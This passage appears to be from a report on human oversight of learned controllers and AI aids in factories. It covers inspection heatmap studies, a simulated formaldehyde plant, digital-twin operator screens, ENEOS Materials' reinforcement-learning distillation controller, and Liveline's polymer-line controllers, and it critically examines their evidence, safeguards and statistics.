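The Siemens and chocolate experiments seem to disagree about explanations mostly because they measured different things. Both found that a highlight in the right place helps a great deal. Senoner and colleagues used a real program that was rarely wrong, and they did not report results for misplaced heatmaps separately, so the average would have hidden any harm from them. Searching the rest of the picture was probably also easier at Siemens, where people knew the products, had a faultless board to compare with and could take about ten seconds per photograph. Their experience may have helped them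 recover from a bad highlight, but it seems to explain little of the benefit from good ones. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board test with untrained people online, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the employees.

The chocolate figures also allow a rough estimate of how bad the highlights would have to be before a plant should remove them. On a faulty mould with a "faulty" verdict, a correct box reduces misses by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced one adds 24.8. If m is the share of misplaced boxes, the two effects cancel when

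30.8 × (1 − m) = 24.8 × m, so m ≈ 0.55

By this estimate, boxes do more good than harm unless more than half are misplaced. This assumes that people respond to a misplaced box the same way no matter how often they see one. Müller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on reliable cues and so made more mistakes on the rare occasions when a cue was wrong. A plant that improves its boxes should therefore expect fewer misplaced ones, but people may be more likely to miss a fault when a box is misplaced.

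### Upsets in a simulated formaldehyde plant

A control-room operator has to work out which of many readings matter, whereas an inspector judges one item at a time. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) studied the operator's task with a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and has 80 different alarms. The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, with a few staff. Each had an hour of training and then an hour to deal with three process upsets.

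In the first upset, the pressure controller on the methanol tank failed and the participant had to work a nitrogen valve by hand. In the second, the valve failed, so the participant had to discover this and switch to a backup. The third began when a temperature controller downstream of the reactor failed. The manual control for the cooling water also failed, so the participant had to watch the reactor's temperature and call a supervisor.

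The volunteers formed four equal groups:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white, whatever their importance | Paper booklet |
| 2 | Red, orange or yellow by priority | Paper booklet |
| 3 | Red, orange or yellow by priority | On screen |
| 4 | Red, orange or yellow by priority | On screen, with AI recommendations |

Each group differs from the one above it in only one respect, so comparing Groups 1 and 2 tests the effect of the alarm colours, comparing Groups 2 and 3 tests paper against a screen, and comparing Groups 3 and 4 tests the effect of the AI.

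Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that alarm colours clearly affected performance. Group 1 took longer than the others to react and respond. Its members opened more screens than they needed and acknowledged more alarms, and some worked through the wrong procedure before finding the right one.

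Group 2, which had coloured alarms and a paper booklet, rated its procedural support slightly higher on average than the other groups did, so the ratings did not follow the order of technical sophistication. This is weak evidence in favour of paper, because an experiment with 23 people in a group can reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. The ratings also measure how well supported people feel, which may have little to do with how quickly they fix the fault. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that operators will feel better supported once their procedures move to a screen with AI advice.

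In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared people with and without AI decision support in an experiment with 47 participants. The software detected deviations in the process and recommended actions, with specific values for the current situation. Participants who had it performed significantly better and reported a lower workload. In an older experiment that Abbas and colleagues describe, 32 graduate students diagnosed abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant, and decision support cut both their errors and their decision time by a quarter.

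The results on situation awareness are harder to interpret. Abbas and colleagues report that awareness improved in these scenarios, but warn that the system could reduce awareness and lead people to rely on it too much. They measured awareness partly by asking participants to rate their own and partly by questioning them during the task. The two methods can disagree, because someone following a clear recommendation may feel well informed and still be unable to predict what the reactor will do if the recommendation is wrong.

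Many people in Group 4 also hardly used the AI. Amazu and colleagues observed that many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when running out of time. Several did not notice its suggestions at first. Those who tried to follow both sources at once sometimes thought the two conflicted and gave up on the AI. Comparing Groups 3 and 4 therefore measures the effect of offering advice, which may be quite different from the effect of following it.

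Other mistakes had nothing to do with AI. In the third upset, the supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, and none did. When a procedure did not specify how long to wait after an action, people were tempted to act again immediately. Others assumed that a correct action had failed and tried something else. On the imaginary extruder, where the melt takes two minutes to follow a change of settings, an impatient operator could easily make three corrections when one was enough. One participant shut down the simulated plant while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. The designers had already recoloured the shutdown button after an earlier mix-up.

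Abbas and colleagues also used the records to predict whether a participant would handle the upset successfully. Their statistical model, which used the process data and the participant's actions, was 95.8% accurate. They suggest that such a system could take over, or request permission to, when it predicts that a person will fail. However, the accuracy figure needs to be compared with the share of participants who succeeded. If 90% had succeeded, a program that always predicted success would have been 90% accurate without detecting a single failure. Plant managers would need to know how many failures the model caught and how often it would have interrupted someone who was coping.

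### A digital twin as the operator's screen

A digital twin can also replace the conventional screen. Jessica Ortiz and colleagues at two universities in Ecuador tested this with a laboratory machine that moves bottles along a conveyor and fills them. They published the test in *The International Journal of Advanced Manufacturing Technology* in September 2026, and Nordqvist (2026) describes it in *Digital twin lets operators supervise bottling equipment in laboratory test*. The twin shows the machine as a three-dimensional scene, where an operator can ask to start, stop or reset the process or change a setting.

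In this arrangement, the person sends each request to the PLC, which checks it against its own program before acting. The machine's new state then appears in the twin. A request took 42 milliseconds on average to reach the PLC, the process took 180 to respond, and updates took 78 to reach the twin. The total of 300 milliseconds is close to the 302 that the researchers measured for the full cycle. That delay would hardly matter to someone supervising a filling machine. The conventional emergency stop should still have its own wiring, because one of the 100 test cycles failed.

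A single failure in 100 attempts leaves the true failure rate very uncertain. Let p be the chance that a cycle fails, and assume that each cycle is independent of the others. The usual 95% interval excludes any p so high that one failure or none would be a surprise, and any p so low that even one failure would be. Its limits solve

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100 × p × (1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 5.4%

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.025%

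The true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 4,000 commands to one in 18. An operator who sends 50 commands a shift could therefore see anything from one failure every 79 shifts to nearly three per shift. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one command in 1,000 fails, the researchers would need about 3,000 consecutive cycles without a failure. They would also have to include tests on a busy or faulty network, since failures caused by poor connections tend to occur in clusters.

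The type of failure matters as much as the rate. If a stop request is lost and the twin still shows the conveyor moving, the operator can see that something is wrong and press the button again. But if the twin shows the conveyor stopped while the real one is still moving, the operator may reach into the machine.

Ortiz and colleagues also asked 26 people to do the same tasks with the twin and with Siemens WinCC, a conventional operator's screen. They took about as long with either, but made fewer mistakes with the twin and reported a lower workload. All were undergraduates who knew something about industrial automation, and all used WinCC first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Suppose the two screens were equally good, but practice cut a person's mistakes from six in the first session to four in the second. The twin would then appear to prevent a third of mistakes. If half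 of the students had started with the twin, each screen would have averaged five mistakes. Müller and colleagues varied the order of their trials with and without boxes for this reason. The result for the twin is encouraging, but a second trial with the order reversed could show that much of the apparent benefit came from practice.

### Calling a remote operator

Kaarlela, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber-Physical Digital Factory Architecture as the Enabler of Disembodied Work*, propose a factory in which machines run by themselves and people supervise by exception. When the software's confidence falls below a set threshold, or a safety condition fails, control passes to an operator, who may be far away and uses a virtual-reality headset or a similar display. The operator can do the difficult part by hand and then return control to the software. This also teaches the machine, because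 the system stores new sequences of actions and can repeat them later.

One example is a robot that takes electric-car batteries apart. If a screw has corroded or broken, the robot pauses until somebody deals with the screw. Its vision software finds 96.5% of connectors, and 98.1% of the connectors it reports are real. For wires, the figures are only 82% and 74%. A confidence threshold can catch many of these errors, but only those where the software's confidence is low. If nine out of ten missed connectors triggered a call to a person, the robot would still miss three or four of every 1,000 connectors without calling anyone.

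Kaarlela and colleagues compare their design with the Simplex architecture, except that their fallback is a person instead of a simple controller. They acknowledge that safety then depends on how quickly that person responds. In their systems, a signal's round trip took between 431 milliseconds and 1.6 seconds, with an average of 563 milliseconds. A robot arm moving at a quarter of a metre a second travels 14 cm in the average delay and 40 cm in the longest. If the operator needs another ten seconds to put on a headset and understand the scene, the arm travels more than two and a half metres. The robot therefore has to stop before it calls the operator, as the battery robot does, and a separate safety monitor has to enforce speeds and distances continuously. Stopping to wait would suit an extruder less well, because its barrel contains hot plastic.

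The evidence so far is about equipment. Kaarlela and colleagues draw on three systems, for machining, surface finishing and battery disassembly, which researchers built and tested separately, never as one factory. The measurements cover network delay and recognition accuracy, but not how long operators took to respond, how often they misjudged the situation, or what happened when two machines needed the same person at once. A remote operator looking after ten machines would regularly face that last problem. If each machine needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 9% of the time.

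### Rare faults and long shifts

Participants in all the inspection and control-room experiments knew there would be faults and did not have to wait long for them. At Siemens, one board in seven was defective, and at five seconds per board most people could finish in under 20 minutes. The Siemens workers finished within Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention. Two-thirds of the chocolate moulds were faulty. Volunteers in the formaldehyde experiment handled three upsets in an hour. By contrast, an operator of the extruder with one faulty hour in every 1,000 might wait more than six months for a single fault.

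If defects were rare, most of the program's warnings would also be false, as with the extruder's alarms. The Siemens program flagged 29 of the 200 boards, and 26 of those were defective, so about nine in ten flags were correct. If only one board in 1,000 were defective, the same program would flag about 93 defective boards and 1,740 good ones in a run of 100,000, and only about one flag in 20 would be correct. The experiment did not test whether people shown heatmaps would keep looking carefully when 19 out of 20 flags were false. The plant could lower the program's threshold to reduce false alarms, but the program would then miss more defects.

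Short trials provide even less evidence about fading skills. The formaldehyde volunteers had finished their training minutes earlier, and most had not run a plant long enough to develop skills that could fade. The Siemens employees had years of practice in recognising bad boards. Their success with a heatmap is encouraging for a factory that introduces one now, but it is little guide to how people would perform if they had never inspected boards without one.

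A longer experiment could test this, but it would take many hours of participants' time because a failure can surprise each person only once. After that, they expect another. Suppose researchers compared two arrangements, with 23 people in each, and had everyone watch a normal process for 40 eight-hour shifts before the first failure. That would take 14,720 hours, or more than eight years of one person's working time, to produce 46 observations. Short sessions with frequent faults are a reasonable way to save time, but they measure people at their most alert.

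A factory is better placed to collect such evidence because it already employs people to monitor its machines. Each month, it could add a few marked defective boards to normal production, show the heatmap in the wrong place on some of them, and record how many reach the end of the line. On a continuous process, where deliberate faults would be wasteful or dangerous, a plant could present an unexpected fault on a simulator during an ordinary shift and compare the responses of operators who have gone different lengths of time without manual control. Records of when operators override a working controller would add evidence from real decisions, provided someone also establishes whether each override was right.

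## Two learned controllers in daily use: a distillation column and polymer lines

A reinforcement learning program has operated two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, since January 2022, except during plant shutdowns. ENEOS Materials, a maker of synthetic rubber, owns the column, and the control-equipment company Yokogawa supplied the program. Liveline Technologies has run learned controllers on polymer lines for the car industry since 2023. Both systems have run during night shifts, repairs and changes of raw material, which the laboratory experiments did not include.

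Almost every figure on either system comes from a company that sells or uses it. Yokogawa wrote or sponsored most accounts of the column. Everyone who wrote the paper on Liveline's system works for Liveline, and they acknowledge that the numbers come from internal dashboards that no third party has audited.

### Two valves, every 15 minutes

The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. A distillation column heats a mixture of liquids so that the one with the lower boiling point rises as vapour while the other collects at the bottom. Butadiene and the substances mixed with it boil at similar temperatures, so a small disturbance can spoil the separation. The column runs on both steam and waste heat. The waste heat saves steam, but its supply varies. Rain or a cold night also changes conditions inside the column.

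According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as they could. The plant had tried to automate this with PID control and with advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model to predict the process and supply setpoints to PID loops. Neither worked well enough, so operators entered valve positions by hand in the distributed control system (DCS), a process plant's equivalent of PLCs and operator screens.

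Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that the company looked for a process of this kind and left alone the loops that PID or APC already handled well. That choice was sensible, but it means the column shows how a learned controller compares with manual work, not whether one would beat a PID loop that already works well.

### From simulator to valves

The project began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and let the program learn there by trial and error (Yokogawa, 2022). They then gave the trained controller past operating data and checked whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. The test data covered a year of real operation, according to the *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a Japanese government document from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention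 of Petroleum Complexes. Engineers can use old data to judge whether a proposed valve position looks sensible, but not to find out how the column would have responded to it.

The controller was then tested on live data, and veteran operators judged whether its instructions were satisfactory. If engineers found its behaviour hard to explain or could not see a clear energy benefit, they sent it back for more training.

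For the following six months the controller only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. If recommendations came as often as the operators' own adjustments had, operators reviewed about 17,500 of them. The companies' accounts don't give the share that operators rejected or say whether it fell over the six months, which would be useful for another plant to know.

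The controller then ran the valves by itself for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa, reports that the companies had set a target in advance of at least 30 days before a scheduled shutdown. Hasegawa also writes that the column had made good product most of the time under manual control, with occasional brief upsets. The 35 days of good product therefore show that the controller did not harm quality, but they provide little evidence of whether it improved quality.

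Operators were less relaxed than the result suggests. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. It is a good sign that they were watching closely enough to be worried, but the calls also suggest that they did not feel free to use the override without asking. There is probably time for a phone call on a column that people used to adjust every 15 minutes, but a five-minute call on the imaginary extruder would mean losing 300 pieces.

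The controller returned to service in April 2022 after maintenance. In March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it after it had handled outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C over the year. According to Sakura, by 2026 it had been in use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the same model or a new version restarted in April. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant. The later customer story describes a new, more stable version that Yokogawa had changed in light of ENEOS Materials' data. Both could be true if the announcement referred to a later change, or if "same" meant the same basic design. The difference matters because hours run by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

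### How the algorithm learns

The program uses an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. An earlier version trained robots with many joints. Published work explains the algorithm's main ideas, which its name roughly describes.

*Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) gives the base method. For each situation, the program stores a number for every possible action, its preference. It then picks an action with probability

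P(action) = exp(η × preference) / sum of exp(η × preference) over all actions

where η sets how strongly it favours the best one. If opening a valve slightly has a preference of 1.0, leaving it alone has 0.5, and η is 2, the program opens the valve 73% of the time. After each round it raises the preference for actions that turned out better than its average for that situation, and lowers the others. Because preferences change by small corrections to their old values, a single misleading trial does limited damage.

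"Factorial" refers to splitting up the actions. If each of two valves can make five moves, there are 25 combinations, but a program that treats the valves separately has only ten numbers to learn. With ten valves, there are nearly ten million combinations but only 50 numbers to learn. "Kernel" refers to a measure of similarity, which lets the program apply what it learned at one liquid level and outside temperature to similar conditions without having to try them all.

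Yokogawa says that FKDPP typically needs about 30 learning trials. This is an experimental finding, and the theory behind the base method is much too cautious to explain it. The proof in *Dynamic Policy Programming* limits how far the learned values can be from the ideal ones after k rounds. Even with no approximation errors, the limit is

γ × (4V + ln L / η) / ((1 − γ) × k)

where V is the largest possible total score, L is the number of actions, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future scores. With V = 10, L = 25, η = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit after 30 rounds is about 13. That is more than the largest possible score, so it guarantees nothing useful. Doubling the number of rounds halves it.

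The best published test of a closely related method is *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020). On a commercial simulator of a whole chemical plant, the method learned to run the process stably and made more product, performing comparably to a leading model-based controller. In *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022) worked on making such methods improve steadily even when the learning settings are badly chosen. The count of thirty trials may therefore leave out a good deal of human work in choosing those settings.

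People also have to write the reward function, which scores the program's results. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who worked on FKDPP, calls its design the key to reinforcement learning. A Yokogawa consultant interviewed in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) explains that the program loses points as it moves away from the desired outcome and towards set boundaries. The companies' accounts of the column do not give the function's formula, so an outsider cannot check how it weighs steam use against keeping the level steady.

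### The limits around it, and the steam it saves

A penalty during training only discourages a bad action. In the running plant, separate rules limit what the controller may do. The 2021 government document specifies that the controller's output must stay within the equipment's allowable operating range, and Sakura describes rule-based limits on the live system. The DCS alarms and interlocks stay active, as do the plant's emergency shutdown devices. Staff say the controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and they would like it to stay within 2%.

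In *Smart control, real impact*, Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025) put the controller on a separate computer between the control room and the plant-wide systems and connect it to the DCS. It writes valve positions directly, whereas many learned controllers only write setpoints. On the extruder, a wrong temperature setpoint still passes through a PID loop, which at least brings the barrel to that temperature smoothly. This controller has no such loop between it and the valves, so the limits on its output matter more.

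ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa report a 40% saving in steam compared with manual control. A footnote to the 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that job took 10 tonnes an hour, it would now take 6, while steam use elsewhere in the plant would be unchanged. The figure also compares two different periods. If more waste heat was available in the second, some of the saving would be due to that heat rather than the controller. A fairer test would alternate manual and learned control week by week, but a plant that has just stopped adjusting valves by hand has little reason to start again for an experiment.

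### What four good years can prove

Plant staff told Yokogawa that the controller's reliability was 100%. Four years contain about 35,000 hours, and slightly fewer once shutdowns are taken off. If failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

This falls below 5% when λT is more than 3. A record of T hours without a failure therefore gives 95% confidence that failures are no more frequent than one in T/3 hours. Ladkin (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, confirms this rule for software, where 300,000 hours without a failure would support a rate of at most one failure in 100,000 hours.

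| Record without a failure | Failure rate it can rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 840 hours (the 35-day run) | More than one in 280 hours, or about 12 days |
| 35,000 hours (four years) | More than one in 11,700 hours, or about 16 months |
| 300,000 hours (34 years) | More than one in 100,000 hours, the weak end of SIL 1 |

So four years without a failure are still compatible with an average of one failure every year and a half. One failure in that time would rule out only rates above about one every ten months.

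The column's controller does not need to reach SIL 1 because it is not a safety function. The calculation gives a reason not to make it one on the strength of its record. Kenexis, a functional-safety consultancy, cites a similar rule in IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants. When engineers estimate how often an ordinary control system will start a dangerous event, they may not assume a rate below one such failure per 100,000 hours, however good its history.

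The calculation also favors the controller by assuming that the same version ran throughout and that future conditions will resemble past ones. It counts "no problems related to the model" as no failures, although an operator or a limit may have stopped some bad moves before anyone classed them as problems. A log of how often the output reached its limits would help show whether this happened.

More installations would add operating hours faster than more years on one column. Nine similar columns would pass 300,000 hours in four years. Yokogawa's next large installation, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, is quite different. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes several coordinated FKDPP controllers used there to remove acid gases. The companies introduced them in three phases and were still evaluating them at the time of the announcement.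 Cook (2025) gives the reported savings as 10 to 15% of steam and of amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% of electricity. Operating hours at Fadhili will provide some evidence about the general method but little about its control of two valves in Yokkaichi.

Yokogawa also sells FKDPP for small controllers beside individual machines. At the launch, Yokogawa (2023) advertised control cycles as short as 0.01 seconds and said that people without AI expertise could create a controller. In its demonstration, an experimental furnace settled in about 10 minutes, compared with 30 under an automatically tuned PID loop. At the fastest cycle, a controller could act 90,000 times in the 15 minutes that used to pass between valve adjustments, so nobody could review its decisions as the Yokkaichi operators did. Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service* warns that the software does not guarantee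 the best control model. Its standard simulator handles one input and one output, so even a process with two valves needs separate advice from the company.

### Liveline's twins and controllers

ENEOS Materials spent 18 months on one controller, whereas Liveline has to maintain more than 200, one for each product on each line, and each has its own digital twin to train on. The scoring rule that Gu and colleagues use for this training gives each output a penalty of α times the square of its predicted distance from the target, plus β if the prediction is outside its limits. The score is minus the sum of these penalties, so the engineers' choices of α and β determine which outputs the controller favors when it cannot bring them all to target. Suppose one setting on the extruder gives a width of 40.3 mm and a melt temperature of 212 °C, and another gives 40.0 mm and 216 °C. The targets are 40.0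 mm and 210 °C, and every value is within its limits. If α is 10 for width and 0.1 for temperature, the first setting scores −1.3 and the second −3.6, so the controller learns to choose the first. If the engineer lowers α for temperature to 0.02, the scores become −0.98 and −0.72, and the controller learns to choose the second, hotter setting. It will also choose a setting that puts a prediction outside its limits if this improves the rest of the score by more than β.

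A program called the Conductor checks all the models at a plant every week. It starts retraining if performance has dropped, if someone has changed the equipment, or if enough new data have accumulated. Several candidate twins are then compared by backtesting, which means testing them on production runs that Liveline kept out of the training data. If the best twin passes, several candidate controllers train on it and are compared with each other. If only the controller's performance has dropped, the Conductor retrains it on the existing twin.

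Half of the score for twins depends on whether predictions rise and fall in the right order, and another 30% depends on the median error. Gu and colleagues chose the median because factory data contain many false readings that would distort an average. But nearly half the predictions can be badly wrong without affecting the median. If a twin's errors on five predictions are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 2 and 3, for example, the median is still 0.1. Some of the bad predictions may come from the unusual conditions in which a controller most needs a good twin.

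### How many models would a person have to review?

Gu and colleagues report an average of 3.2 retraining cycles per product each quarter. If that applies to each of 200 pairs, the total is

200 × 3.2 = 640 cycles a quarter

and up to 1,280 new models, since a cycle can produce both a twin and a controller. They also report that 78% of retrained models pass backtesting, which leaves about 500 new controllers a quarter, or around 400 if the twin and the controller each have to pass separately. An engineer who gave each of 500 controllers an hour would do nothing else all quarter. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take nearly ten hours a week, and it is doubtful what anyone could learn about a neural network in 15 minutes.

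A new version lasts about four weeks on average before the next cycle, so a six-month advice period like the one ENEOS Materials used would last about six times as long as the version itself. Each version also runs too briefly to provide much evidence of its safety, because four weeks without a failure can only rule out failure rates above one in about 230 hours. Liveline reports no safety incidents attributed to its learned controllers. Ten lines running day and night for three years would provide at most 263,000 hours, spread over thousands of versions. The lack of reported incidents is reassuring about the whole arrangement, including the interlocks, but much less informative about a newly installed controller.

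### Five safeguards, and the PID controller behind them

Since people cannot review each model, Liveline relies on five safeguards. Gu and colleagues list them in order of increasing importance:

1. **Fault isolation.** About 2% of the messages between the programs fail, and the software sets them aside and sends them again.
2. **Data checks.** The software rejects 8 to 12% of data packages because they do not represent the conditions that the model has to learn.
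3. **The operator-trust term.** Controllers lose points for departing from the setpoints that operators used.
4. **Deployment tests.** A new model has to beat the one in service and meet fixed minimum standards.
5. **PID fallback.** An ordinary PID controller runs in parallel and takes over if the learned one is unavailable, proposes a setpoint outside its range, or gives way to an operator's override.

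Only the PID fallback acts while the line is running. The other safeguards determine which controller is deployed. The deployment tests rely partly on the digital twin used to train the candidate controllers, so the tests can share the twin's errors.

The data checks become harder to pass as control improves. For each output, the software finds the range that holds the middle half of the readings and calculates how much of the permitted band it covers. If the strip may measure 39.5 to 40.5 mm and the middle half of readings lie between 39.9 and 40.1 mm, the overlap is 20%. Liveline requires a minimum overlap so that the data include some pieces near the limits, from which a controller can learn where the limits are. A steadier line makes fewer such pieces, so data recorded under a successful controller are less useful for training its replacement.

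The PID fallback is used regularly. It has taken over between models and in an early installation where the learned controller's setpoints went beyond what operators were comfortable with. In Gu and colleagues' design, a line also returns to PID when retraining fails. With 22% of models failing their tests, that could happen roughly 140 times a quarter.

A PID controller running in parallel can change the screw speed abruptly when it takes over. If the learned controller holds the strip 0.1 mm too wide for an hour, the idle PID controller keeps adding up an error it cannot correct, and reaches 360 millimetre-seconds. With a gain of 0.01 revolutions a minute per millimetre-second, it would cut the screw speed by 3.6 revolutions a minute as soon as it took over. Engineers normally prevent such a jump by making the idle controller follow the active one's settings. Gu and colleagues report that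 production continued without interruption every time the fallback took over.

### Does likeness to past practice measure trust?

The final score for a controller is

score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × Cpk − 0.5 × departure from the operators' setpoints

where Cpk, the process capability index, measures how comfortably the product stays within its limits. Suppose that all three quantities run from 0 to 1. A controller with a reward of 0.8, a Cpk of 0.9 and a departure of 0.4 scores 0.22. A more conventional one with 0.6, 0.7 and 0.05 scores 0.295, and it goes into service even though its predicted results are worse.

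Gu and colleagues justify this with a six-month trial at one plant. With the departure term switched off, operators overrode 23% of the controllers, although all had met the standards for accuracy and Cpk. The trial covered only 15 controllers, of which three would be 20% and four would be 27%, so the reported percentage must have a different base or contain a mistake. With so few controllers, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 55%. Gu and colleagues also give no override rate with the term switched on, so readers can't tell how much it helped.

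It's also unclear whether the operators were right to override the controllers. If they were, the controllers may have learned to exploit an error in the twin, and the term works partly as a safety measure by keeping them near familiar settings. If the controllers were better than the operators, the term rejects good settings to avoid disagreements with operators. Finding out would require investigating each override, which Gu and colleagues do not report having done.

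Past practice isn't always safe. If operators have run a barrel too hot for years because it makes the strip look glossy, the term rewards a controller for doing the same. The formula can also miss erratic behaviour because, as published, it averages the differences between proposed and actual setpoints before taking the magnitude. If operators used 60 revolutions a minute, a controller that alternated between 50 and 70 would have an average difference of zero.

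The baseline for comparison may also shift over time. Once a learned controller is running the line, most of the newest recorded setpoints are its own. If Liveline compares each new version with recent records, every version could move the screw speed by one revolution a minute and still stay close to them. After ten such changes in the same direction, the speed would be ten revolutions a minute from any that a person chose. Comparing every version with a fixed period of manual operation would prevent this, although the records from that period would slowly become out of date.

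At Yokkaichi, such a term might have ruled out the behaviour that the plant values. Staff there say that the controller moves valves in ways people would never think of, and that they learn from watching it. They came to accept these movements after months of seeing the results. Liveline gets acceptance much faster by choosing controllers that surprise people less. But operators who rarely disagree with a controller get little practice in deciding when to overrule it.

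### What a gain in Cpk means for defects

Liveline's headline result is a 28 to 45% improvement in Cpk. The index compares the distance from the average to the nearest limit with the spread of the product:

Cpk = the smaller of (upper limit − average) / 3σ and (average − lower limit) / 3σ

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the strip may measure 39.5 to 40.5 mm and σ is 0.1 mm. If the average is 40.0 mm, Cpk is 0.5 / 0.3, or 1.67. If the average moves to 40.2 mm, Cpk falls to 1.0, even though the strip is just as consistent as before.

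If the average is in the middle and the measurements follow a bell curve, Cpk gives the share of defects. The value of an improvement then depends heavily on the starting point:

| Starting Cpk | Defects per million | After a 28% gain | After a 45% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 22,600 | 3,500 | 950 |
| 1.00 | 2,700 | 120 | 14 |
| 2.63 | Far below one | Far below one | Far below one |

Liveline started from a Cpk of 2.63. If measurements follow a bell curve, an extruder with that Cpk, making 60 pieces a minute nonstop, would produce a defect about once in ten million years. Raising the Cpk to between 3.37 and 3.81 therefore prevents practically no defects of the kind the index measures. Real lines make scrap far more often because of blocked dies, bad lots of plastic and dirty gauges, which the bell curve doesn't cover.

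The gain represents a 22 to 31% drop in variation if the average stays the same. With the strip's limits, σ would fall from 0.063 mm to between 0.044 and 0.049 mm. A manufacturer could then promise a tighter tolerance, or aim for a slightly narrower strip to save plastic.

The figures are also averages over many outputs, so they can hide a weak one. If one output has a Cpk of 4.5 and another has 0.76, the average is 2.63, but the second output still fails 2.3% of the time. Raising the first to 5.98 would lift the average by 28% without preventing any of those failures. Separate results for the worst output would be far more informative.

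The starting value is partly calculated, because Gu and colleagues produced the "uncontrolled" baseline by feeding recorded setpoints into the twin. They say they compared all three methods on identical production runs. A real run happens only once, so if the runs were identical, at least two of the three results came from simulation. Liveline's software also removes outliers and smooths its data before training. If the Cpk values were calculated from smoothed data, they are higher than those of the actual pieces.

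A tuned PID controller reached 3.05 in the same comparison, and the learned controllers did 10 to 25% better. This margin is more relevant to most factories than the margin over an uncorrected line, since few would otherwise leave the line uncorrected. Whether the improvement justifies replacing hundreds of controllers every quarter depends on how much a plant would earn from tighter tolerances.

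### Who does what now

| | ENEOS Materials' column | Liveline's polymer lines |
|---|---|---|
| What the controller sets | The positions of two valves | Setpoints |
| Who accepts a new controller | Engineers and operators, over several months for the first one | Software, after backtesting |
| What people choose beforehand | The score, the output limits and the interlocks | The score for each product, the product limits and each plant's test standards |
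| What operators do in normal running | Watch the column, and stop the controller if they are worried | Watch the line, and override setpoints they do not accept |
| What takes over | Operators using the DCS | A PID controller |

Both plants use override, with some exception at Liveline, where the software switches to PID automatically when a setpoint is out of range. Liveline's engineers now mostly judge the rules that select controllers rather than the controllers themselves. Gu and colleagues found that retraining thresholds suitable for one plant were too sensitive or too lenient at another, and that someone had to review the data checks from time to time so that they did not silently reject good data. A mistake in one of these rules can affect hundreds of controllers before anyone reviews the rule again.

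ENEOS Materials has only one controller to understand, but it relies more on its operators. Staff say it is simple to stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. For these two valves, normal operation meant that a person adjusted them every 15 minutes, because PID and APC had never worked. In 2022 everyone on the team had done this recently. An operator who joined later may never have controlled the column by hand through a rainstorm, and the companies do not report whether anyone still rehearses it.

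## What companies, managers and workers report from factories

ENEOS Materials and Liveline's customers let learned software move a valve or change a setpoint, but few other factories do. Deloitte's *AI in manufacturing*, a survey of more than 140 manufacturers, found that 42% used machine learning but only 18% reported closed-loop systems or "physical AI", a loose term that also includes robots. More often, software inspects parts, warns of a fault, tests a layout or investigates a problem, and a person takes the next step.

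The most detailed accounts of these uses come from the companies themselves and from the firms that sell them the software. The carmaker Audi, the drinks and snacks company PepsiCo and several electronics manufacturers have published enough to show roughly who decides what:

| Use | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and weld inspection at Audi | Judges labels, welds and weld spatter | Spot-check labels and examine suspect welds |
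| Line control on Audi's local servers | Runs the control programs for about 100 robots | Write and update those programs |
| Digital twins at PepsiCo | Simulates changes to a plant | Choose a change and build it |
| AI agents in electronics factories | Investigates faults and recommends corrections | Review the decisions that developers have reserved for them |

### Inspection and fault warnings at Audi

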